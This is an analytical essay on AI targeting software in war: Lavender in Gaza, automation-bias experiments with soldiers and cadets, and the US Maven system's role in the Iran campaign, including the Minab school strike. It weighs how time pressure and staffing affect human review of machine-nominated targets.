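The IDF denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported the denial and noted that the accusations came from unnamed sources whose accounts nobody had verified. The IDF told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. According to Space War, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must then approve it.

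These rules would answer the critics if officers followed them. The comparison of the two accounts in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also depends on how targets are vetted after the machine's initial analysis. An Israeli intelligence officer reportedly thought that people could not feasibly review every target AI produced, according to The Conversation. The second approval may also have added little. A former senior official told Dwoskin that reports to commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Without that information, a commander can't tell which recommendations need closer review.

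In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the American researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the most famous detail in the early reports, that officers had only seconds to decide, was likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept in their rules of engagement. They cite Dwoskin's investigation.

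That investigation supports them only in part. According to the version in the NZ Herald, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war, and vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But the same article reports that when the war began, the IDF cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people with no confirmation. Another source said that, at certain times, the only confirmation required was that the target was male. This source thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said that officers "sometimes cut all the work".

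Twenty seconds was therefore probably not the general rule, but some officers may well have worked that way. The accounts could all be true of different units and weeks, and outsiders can't tell how common each practice was. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy. The analyst who wrote it for the British defence think tank had at first thought that Gospel played a more limited role. The conclusion about speed and accuracy is better supported than any particular number of seconds.

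### A queue of one hundred names

An invented example shows how much time a proper review would take. Software nominates 100 people a day, and somebody has to review each nomination.

| Time per nomination | Work per day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 50 hours | 7 |
| 5 hours | 500 hours | 63 |

Suppose that ten of the 100 names are wrong, and that a reviewer spots one of them in 20-second reviews but eight in half-hour reviews. The longer reviews prevent seven more wrongful approvals a day and take about 49 more hours of work, or seven hours for each person saved from a mistaken attack. A modern army can hardly claim that this is too much work.

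Even an army with only one reviewer doesn't have to rush. Given 100 nominations, that person can spend half an hour on each of 16 today and leave the other 84 for later. The reviewer runs short of time because a commander wants decisions on all 100 today, not because software produced a long list.

The figures from Gaza roughly support the same conclusion. Spending half an hour checking each of the 400 or so targets that the IDF attacked every day would have taken about 27 people, and the targeting centre reportedly had 300. Many of the 300 must have had other jobs, and the software may have nominated far more targets than the IDF attacked. But an Israeli colonel said early in the war that the army could assemble new targets faster than it attacked them, according to a newspaper report that Nadibaidze and colleagues quote. If so, many approved targets were waiting for an aircraft, and the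 army could have approved fewer and checked them better without making fewer attacks.

Some proposals for stricter review would require more staff. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want American operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If each target received three half-hour reviews, a hypothetical list of 100 targets a day would take 150 hours to review, or 19 people working eight-hour shifts.

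More staff would not always help. If a target will vanish in ten minutes, no number of reviewers makes a half-hour wait possible. If the only evidence is the location of a phone, another hour of review adds nothing unless someone collects more evidence. Specialists can also be scarce. According to Dwoskin, Israel's signals intelligence unit cut its Arabic specialists while it hired engineers, and an internal audit found that some of its language software misunderstood important slang. An army can't train fluent linguists in the middle of a war. If commanders respond to every new reviewer by demanding more targets, the time for each target stays the same.

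More time doesn't remove the fear of blame either. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrides the machine will take the blame personally, while one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. They also expect the machine's proposal to act as an anchor, so that reviewers don't move far from it. An officer with these reasons to agree may spend even a half-hour review looking for confirmation.

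### Haste as a legal excuse

Haste can reduce the precautions that are feasible, but Human Rights Watch makes the legal argument that an army should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it then uses as an excuse. It holds an army responsible for missing checks if the army chose a method that left no time to verify targets. The ICRC makes a similar argument about weapons that are too fast for anyone to interrupt.

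A protocol to the CCW, which Human Rights Watch cites, defines feasible precautions as those an attacker can practicably take at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. This wording doesn't distinguish circumstances the enemy created from those the attacker created. A reviewer with 100 names and a 33-minute deadline could truthfully say that nothing more was practicable at the time.

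However, the duty to take precautions falls on everyone who plans or decides on an attack, not just on the last person to approve it. The general who set the deadline could have assigned six more reviewers or accepted a shorter list. A longer check was therefore practicable for the general, so the definition supports Human Rights Watch's case against senior commanders more than its case against the junior officers who carry out their orders.

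The argument needs a limit, because every army decides how many analysts to employ. Any shortage is therefore partly its own doing, but the law can't require an unlimited number. "Military considerations" may also include a real need for speed, such as when a pause would let the enemy move its rocket launchers. A sensible test would be whether the army could have provided more time without an unreasonable military disadvantage. That is easy to answer in the case of the seven reviewers, but it would be harder for an army that could check each target properly only by halting an offensive.

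A fleeting target is a better test of the argument. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which an analyst has chosen a target and new intelligence shows it is about to move. The analyst asks the software for options that use only aircraft already in the area. The available bomb has a larger blast than the one originally planned, so the software produces a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer must weigh the greater danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

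The enemy's movement causes the haste here, and the attack can still be consistent with Human Rights Watch's argument. But the army could have established who or what the target was when the analyst first chose it. It could then use the last few minutes to check what has changed, such as the new bomb and the people now near the target. If nobody did that work earlier, the army is partly responsible for the rush at the end.

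A lack of time also can't make an unidentified person a lawful target. When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the law requires the attacker to treat them as one. If there isn't time to resolve the doubt, the army can't attack. Defence officials may see this as a military disadvantage, but the rule has always required armies to accept it.

### Judgment in the rules

One objection to the critics is that they look for human judgment in the wrong place. Commanders decide what evidence is sufficient, how high a score must be and how many civilian deaths to accept. Experts told +972 Magazine, which published Abraham's reports, that the carnage in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. Kahn and colleagues similarly trace the use of Lavender to confidence levels that commanders accepted.

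This is a good reason to hold the commanders responsible, but it doesn't show that a person selected each target. Suppose a commander lowers the required score from 80 to 70 and the list grows from 10,000 names to 20,000. The commander has decided how much risk of error to accept, but has not considered any of the 10,000 new people. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon makes the same sort of decision, by setting rules and letting a machine apply them. If people exercise judgment only in setting the rules, the advisory system does resemble an autonomous weapon, as the critics claim.

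Rules set beforehand can also be poor. A soldier told Dwoskin about a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many civilians were present by counting the mobile phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided that estimate by the district's usual population. If a building's occupancy came out at 25% or less, the system showed a green light, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. It could also miss a crowded building, since a district with 200 of its 1,000 residents left would come out at 20% even if 60 of them were sheltering in one building. The soldier said that telephoning the residents would have been more accurate but much slower. Whoever chose the 25% threshold did so without knowing who was in those 50 buildings.

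### Remedies for weapons and for lists

Another objection is that the comparison with autonomous weapons may confuse two problems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another. They think weapons with limited autonomy mainly raise questions of reliability and predictability. Software that nominates targets also lets people offload the decision about who should die, even when they formally keep it.

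Because of this difference, the usual limits on a weapon's area and duration do little for a list of names, which needs independent evidence and reviewers with the time and authority to reject entries. After an officer approves a strike, other people may still be able to stop it, such as a pilot who sees children in the street. That safeguard will weaken if armies connect the advice directly to weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that some experimental programmes already let AI cue a weapon automatically for its user.

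Amoroso and colleagues adapt the ICRC's conditions for weapons to require that users can judge whether the software's inferences are true, foresee the effects of acting on them and filter its advice. They also want screens that slow users down at the gravest decisions, a clear division of responsibility and training that makes users more sceptical. These proposals would make sense even if nobody called Lavender a weapon. The argument is stronger if it is limited to the claim that hurried approval removes human control much as an autonomous weapon does, leaving open whether the two are legally the same.

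Supporters object that AI can give people more time to think. Blanchard and Bruun note that software which filters intelligence frees its users from reading all of it and lets them concentrate on harder questions. A former officer told Dwoskin that image-recognition tools in Israel cut a week's search to 30 minutes.

An army chooses how to use the time that targeting software saves. Ten analysts who together work 400 hours a week might spend 36 hours finding each target and four hours checking it, which gives them ten targets a week. If software cuts the search to half an hour per target, the team could still produce ten and spend almost 40 hours checking each one. It could also keep the four-hour check and produce 88 targets, or check each for 20 seconds and produce nearly 800. Buying the software therefore doesn't commit an army to rubber-stamping. In Gaza, by most accounts, the Israeli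 army used much of the saved time to find more targets.

### Deliberation time as a weapon

An army may not be free to decide slowly if its enemy decides quickly. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the race to match rivals' AI, together with nuclear deterrence, is producing a world in which "deliberation time itself becomes weaponized", meaning that armies can deprive each other of time to think.

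If one army cuts the time between finding a target and shelling it from an hour to five minutes, the other side's commanders have five minutes to move their guns. The first army chose its pace, so any time pressure on its officers is induced. The pressure on the officers under fire is inherent, because the shells will arrive whether or not they have decided what to do. They may respond by letting software make more of their decisions, which would put the first army under the same pressure.

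Gaza isn't an example of this, because Hamas had no fast targeting network that forced Israeli officers to decide in seconds, and the reported pressure came from the officers' own superiors. Amoroso and colleagues make the claim about where the competition is heading, and they don't identify a battle that one army won by leaving the other too little time to think. Surprise attacks have always relied on something similar, though, and overloading a review queue is an obvious new way to do it. An enemy that puts out 900 convincing decoys could raise the number of nominations from 100 a day to 1,000. Seven reviewers who used to spend half an hour on each nomination would then have a little over three minutes.

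## Experiments on people who check machine advice

Reviewers with three minutes per nomination might still catch most of the mistakes, or might approve everything. Psychologists have studied how people treat machine advice since the 1990s, and a few recent experiments have used soldiers or cadets. The studies look for *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject it when it is right.

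In a typical experiment, a participant identifies an aircraft as friendly, then sees that the software has classified it as an enemy, and can keep the first answer or switch. Switching counts as automation bias if the aircraft is friendly, and refusing to switch counts as algorithm aversion if it is an enemy.

Researchers need each participant's first answer, given before the machine's advice, to tell whether the participant made a mistake because of that advice or would have made it anyway. They also have to measure how often participants reject correct advice, not just how often they accept wrong advice, since somebody who ignored all advice would never show automation bias. Some participants are told that the same advice comes from a human analyst, so that researchers can test whether it matters that the adviser is a machine.

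### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022.

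Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five were harder, and some of those pictures hid one of the three features completely.

After each answer, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave an opinion. Participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and the advice was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants read that their team couldn't reach them, and they had no chance to change their answer.

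| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
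| Did not follow right AI advice (share of the same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates of 14% and 23%, without explaining the difference. On either count, the cadets' switching rate was roughly half that of the civilians, or slightly over half.

The shares in the last two rows cover both rounds with right advice and rounds with wrong advice. For easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The margins of error are wide (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets) but don't overlap.

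Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well-tested as when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference. The "well-tested" advice was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were relying on an unfounded assurance. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in the "well-tested" adviser as well judged, but it would be only if the description were accurate. An army that buys software because of its maker's claims could be relying on unfounded assurances in the same way.

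West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that this training explains part of the gap between cadets and civilians. The cadets also attended a selective academy and took the survey three years after the civilians, which could have contributed to the gap. Low skill could be another cause, because the civilians scored barely above chance in the practice rounds and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against that explanation, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Even if training explains the gap, other soldiers may not have had it. Horowitz said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study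 finds* (2026).

### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, but the way they count rounds makes this doubtful. A defence official could use the conclusion to argue that the greater danger is soldiers ignoring good software.

The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions gave AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice. The paper analyses 516, apparently including those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", read that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

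The AI should have been right in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258. According to the paper, cadets did not follow right advice in 229 rounds, which would be 89% of those 258. Most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the software, but the comparison between the two failings still depends on the count of 229.

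The same method understates automation bias, because a cadet whose first answer already matches the AI's mistake can't switch to it. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they switched to the AI's answer in about 11% of the rounds in which they were right and the AI was wrong. For civilians, who were right 52% of the time, the figure would be 35%. These estimates are rough, since the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the gap between the groups is real and perhaps larger than published.

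### Israeli personnel and a copied targeting system

The largest experimental study suggests the opposite of what critics fear. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

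Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) says that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns against relying too much on a single study.

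This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a computer because it seems more objective than a colleague, but weaker evidence about whether they catch mistakes. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project's main question as whether decision-makers defer more to AI-generated intelligence or rely more on human assessments. Reviewers who approve colleagues' lists almost automatically are a weak safeguard, even if they are slightly stricter with a machine's. For example, if participants approved 70% of strikes proposed by people and 60% of those proposed by software, they would be stricter with the software but could still have approved most of its wrong targets.

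The abstract also reports that "explainable AI" features, which show users part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. That helps when the recommendation is right, but a plausible explanation may make a wrong one more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Reviewers also need time to read an explanation, and the officers in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name had very little.

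Soldiers' reluctance to harm civilians is reassuring if a person has to approve each attack. But it is a problem for officials who want to make approval optional, because if soldiers hesitate most over the strikes that would harm the most civilians, removing soldiers from the decision would also remove that hesitation.

Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets, even if each is lawful. The law doesn't oblige armies to attack every lawful target, and in the past they left many alone because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them. Software that proposes fifty targets a day reduces that accidental restraint, however carefully people review its proposals. As one response, he and the legal scholar Yuval Shany discuss presuming that a strike proposed with such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky presents his worry about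 the number of targets as theoretical, and leaves open whether an army without the software would cause much less destruction in a bitter urban war.

### Labels on a video screen

Advice sometimes changed people's decisions in both the American and the Israeli experiments, but it made no detectable difference in an Australian one. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to aim a crosshair and shoot. A stranger appeared in each clip, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

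Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones noticeably affected how well the cadets made decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw for themselves.

The first half of that result can reassure defence officials, but the second half is less welcome, because software can't save civilians or time if nobody heeds it. The experiment was also small, with 81 people and 972 decisions split between labelled and unlabelled clips, so it could have missed a modest effect that would matter across thousands of real attacks.

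The cadets in Australia could see the rifle, and those at West Point could see at least part of the aircraft. They could check the advice against the picture in seconds, which nobody can do with a claim that a man belongs to an armed group. These experiments therefore test whether people use evidence in front of them, while the critics worry most about reviewers who don't have the evidence or have no time to look at it.

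### Does haste increase reliance?

A direct test of the critics' claim about haste would change only the time allowed. The West Point experiment also made the pictures more obscured when it shortened the time limit, so a participant who switched may have been short of time, unable to see the aircraft properly, or both. The two limits also differed by only three seconds, so we can learn little from the experiment about the difference between 20 seconds and half an hour.

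Civilian research has tested time pressure more directly, with mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software for pathologists, summarises the literature. One common theory is that time pressure adds to people's mental load, which makes them rely more on the machine. Rice and colleagues found greater reliance under time limits in 2008, but Rieger and Manzey found less reliance in 2022. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task or context.

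Both outcomes make sense, since someone with no time to examine a picture may simply accept the software's advice, while someone who has already formed an impression may have no time to consider the advice and so ignore it. Much then depends on whether people form an impression before they see the advice. The West Point participants had to commit to an answer first, which gave them a position to defend, whereas a reviewer working through a list of nominations starts with the machine's answer. An army could copy the experiment by showing reviewers the evidence before the recommendation, though this would use up some of the time that the software saves.

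Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The advice at West Point was wrong about half the time. Users of a targeting program that is right nine times in ten have far more reason to stop checking it, and an error may come at the end of a long shift.

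Surveys also leave out most of what makes work in a real targeting centre difficult. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, with no queue of names waiting and no superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues accept that standing orders could make personnel trust software more than it deserves. They would attribute the resulting mistakes to the organisation rather than to automation bias, and suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

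### Ten seconds to produce the options

The US Air Force has tested teams of people and software in a more realistic setting. Its trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), concern battle management, which means deciding which forces should respond to which threats. The second trial, in summer 2025, brought operators, companies and military software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

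The software produced recommendations in less than 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. A summary by the Royal Australian Air Force describes the recommendations as "comparably accurate". The War Zone's headline, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, suggests that some contained hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that an AI model produces.

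These results support the officials' claim that software can greatly speed up the preparation of a decision, but they don't measure how well people choose between the options. Suppose a human team offers its commander three plans and the software offers 90. At 20 seconds each, reading all 90 would take half an hour. The commander will probably look at only a few near the top, in which case the software's ranking has already eliminated most of the alternatives.

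Talbert calls this pattern the "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options reach a commander before the commander weighs them. An experiment that presents one recommendation at a time can't detect this trap. A commander could resist automation bias perfectly and reject every bad plan on the screen, but never learn that the best plan was number 40, which was not shown. The West Point study also could not measure mistakes of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them.

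### A careful reviewer with nothing to check

Together, the experiments weaken the common criticism that people who work with targeting software will inevitably defer to it. Trained people sometimes resist bad advice, and some are stricter with machines than with colleagues. Officials who promise to keep a person in the loop can fairly cite these findings. The findings don't support removing that person, because the better people are at catching a machine's mistakes, the more an army loses without them.

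The critics' main argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on automation bias. Even an unbiased reviewer can't pick out the wrong names in 20 seconds from one-line summaries that all look alike, so training reviewers to be sceptical would not help. If commanders insist on targets, the reviewer will approve them, and to an observer this will look just like automation bias.

The West Point result therefore supports more training, but it doesn't show that training can replace time to check the machine's advice. Campaigners shouldn't assume that reviewers will always rubber-stamp that advice. Whether they do probably depends on what they can see, how long they have and what their superiors reward, and nobody has yet varied all three in a military experiment.

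An army could test how time pressure affects the checking of target nominations. It could give working intelligence analysts a set of old nominations, one in ten of which it knows to be wrong, and randomly assign each analyst 20 seconds, three minutes or half an hour per nomination. Every group would have access to the same evidence. Half the analysts would also face a growing queue and a superior who counted approvals. The army would record how many wrong nominations each group approved and how many right ones it rejected. If some of the nominations came from human analysts, the results would also show whether the software adds to the errors or haste causes all of them.

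If the analysts with 20 seconds and a queue caught hardly any mistakes, the critics would be right that such approval adds nothing. Officials could fairly answer that a quick review can still be a real one if the analysts with three minutes caught nearly as many mistakes as those with half an hour. By a standard calculation, about 80 planted mistakes per group are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, provided the analysts' errors are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because some analysts are more careful than others, but a few dozen people working for a week or two could probably provide enough data.

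Analysts who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than usual. Airport security services deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags during ordinary shifts. An army could similarly plant false nominations in a real queue, as long as it could very reliably remove them before anyone ordered a strike.

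## Fast targeting in Iran and self-guided drones in Ukraine

No army has published a test like that, so evidence about haste in real targeting has to come from wars. In the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, people approved targets that software had helped them list. In Ukraine, both armies are trying out drones that make the final choice themselves.

### What Maven does

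American commanders planned much of the Iran campaign with the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir makes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), list six functions of systems like Maven. In a strike they would work roughly like this:

1. The software takes in sensor reports, satellite pictures, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units, and links the items that concern the same place.
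2. It generates suggestions for each user, such as a ranked list of threats and the units best placed to attack them.
3. Users build their own displays and arrange the order of their work.
4. Once someone has decided, the software writes the orders in the correct format and sends them.
5. Everyone works from the same shared information.
6. The software connects directly to other military systems, so nobody has to retype a target's details.

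Only the second function directly affects which targets a commander considers. Most of the others save clerical work, and staff officers probably make fewer mistakes when they don't have to copy coordinates between programs. But the software's suggestions can't be better than the records it takes in.

Maven took years to become useful. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing the system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. It had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command, the top level of US operational headquarters, had licences.

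The best-known figure for Maven's value comes from the same corps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people there did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They base this on a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

The figure is a poor measure of what Maven contributed. The staff in 2003 were running an invasion, while the corps in 2022 was not at war. Computers, satellites and communications had also improved over those 19 years. The comparison also doesn't measure mistakes. Even taken at face value, it is no reason for an army to check less. An army that kept a tenth of the 1,980 people saved would have 198 reviewers and still need only 218 people in all.

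Faster targeting also moves the delay elsewhere. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want more software of this kind, point out that artillery units will use up their ammunition sooner. Planning a day's air missions normally takes 72 hours, so bombers won't take off any earlier with a target list ready in minutes unless that planning speeds up too.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished. Officials told Bloomberg that staff in past conflicts had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before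 Maven.

In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn court declaration that forces using Maven had struck 2,000 targets within 96 hours. By 11 March, when Admiral Cooper made his promise about human decisions, the total had passed 5,500.

| Period | Targets hit | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 96 hours, dates not given | 2,000 | 500 |
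| 28 February to 11 March | more than 5,500 | about 460 |

After the first day, the daily average was only about 410, probably because staff had prepared the opening list in advance. If so, the first day's total depended on how many missiles and aircraft were ready, as well as on how fast anyone could find targets.

Stanley also had a reason to stress how useful the software was. His declaration supported the government's effort to help Elon Musk's company xAI in a lawsuit, and a version of xAI's model Grok runs inside Maven. Common Dreams credited Grok with the 2,000 strikes, but Stanley credits Maven as a whole in the passage that eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes.

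The military case for striking fast on the first day is strong. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and commanders who survive the first day of a war can scatter before the second. The opening strikes did not end the fighting in the air, and hundreds of attack drones still took off every day at the height of the war. The strikes may have reduced the number of drones, but no published evidence settles whether they did.

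But an army can strike targets quickly without having checked them quickly. It can spend three months checking 1,000 buildings and then hit all of them in one day.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was a two-storey elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

Reported death tolls differ. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* cited local authorities' count of more than 170. By late April, Common Dreams had lowered its figure to 155 children and staff. In September, the Bloomberg investigation gave more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg's figure is the best available because it is recent and agrees with Common Dreams' April count.

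The mistake began long before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures suggest that by 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst logged changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff fed the entry into Maven with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

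According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, *The New York Times* found that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But the football pitch was already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the imagery was older than reported, which a newer picture would have fixed, or somebody looked at it and missed the school, in which case it needed a more careful check.

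The Pentagon had nearly finished its own investigation by September but had not released it. Outsiders know of its findings from officials who took part and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They described an accumulation of smaller errors rather than one catastrophic decision, and blamed outdated intelligence, a compressed timetable, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on Maven. Some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

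A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target of the Minab school strike and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, though a criminal court would apply a higher standard. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

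Nobody has established that Maven mistook a school for a base. People had misclassified the site years earlier, and as far as anyone has shown, the software only repeated their mistake and perhaps ranked the site higher as a target. Critics who say that AI chose the school go further than the evidence. Just Security, which has raised concerns about AI in targeting, notes that no one has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. It also cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are right, people who could have acted on the warnings already had them, and better software might have made no difference.

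### Would a slower review have found the school?

Extra time would have helped only if the reviewer had also checked another source, such as a new satellite picture or the analyst's note from 2019. A reviewer with a whole day but only the main database would still have read "Revolutionary Guard" and approved the target. The school operated openly, so its presence wasn't hard to discover.

The time pressure was what Amoroso and colleagues call "induced" and did not come from the threat. In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which officials say compressed the time for finalising targets. But the building had not moved in years, and someone could have corrected its entry long before the war had a date.

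Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which map where civilians live and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were not required but had become routine.

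We can estimate roughly how long the missing work would have taken. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets had no picture from the past two years, and one person needed an hour to obtain and study each new picture, the work would have taken 300 hours. A team of ten, the size of Central Command's before the cuts, would have finished in less than four working days. It's unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the school, but it would have taken little time.

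The case therefore only partly supports the claim that speed erodes checking. Haste made it less likely that someone would notice the school was wrongly labelled, but it did not cause the error. Staff cuts, which had nothing to do with software, also made the error less likely to be noticed.

Supporters of AI can draw a different lesson from the strike. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also argue that the biggest obstacle to better military software is data isolated in separate files, as the analyst's note was. Connecting those files would probably help. The danger is that staff will now rely even more on Maven to notice what they have missed, as officials say some already did before Minab.

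### What Washington made of it

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and three researchers, but nobody from the Pentagon. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make.

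The Minab strike bears out that warning. A target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, yet this one was still struck. The strike is weaker evidence that targeting now moves faster than people can verify, because a person with a current picture could have recognised a school playground in seconds.

Congress knows little about how the Pentagon does this work. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approves strikes, and that he was not seeking more.

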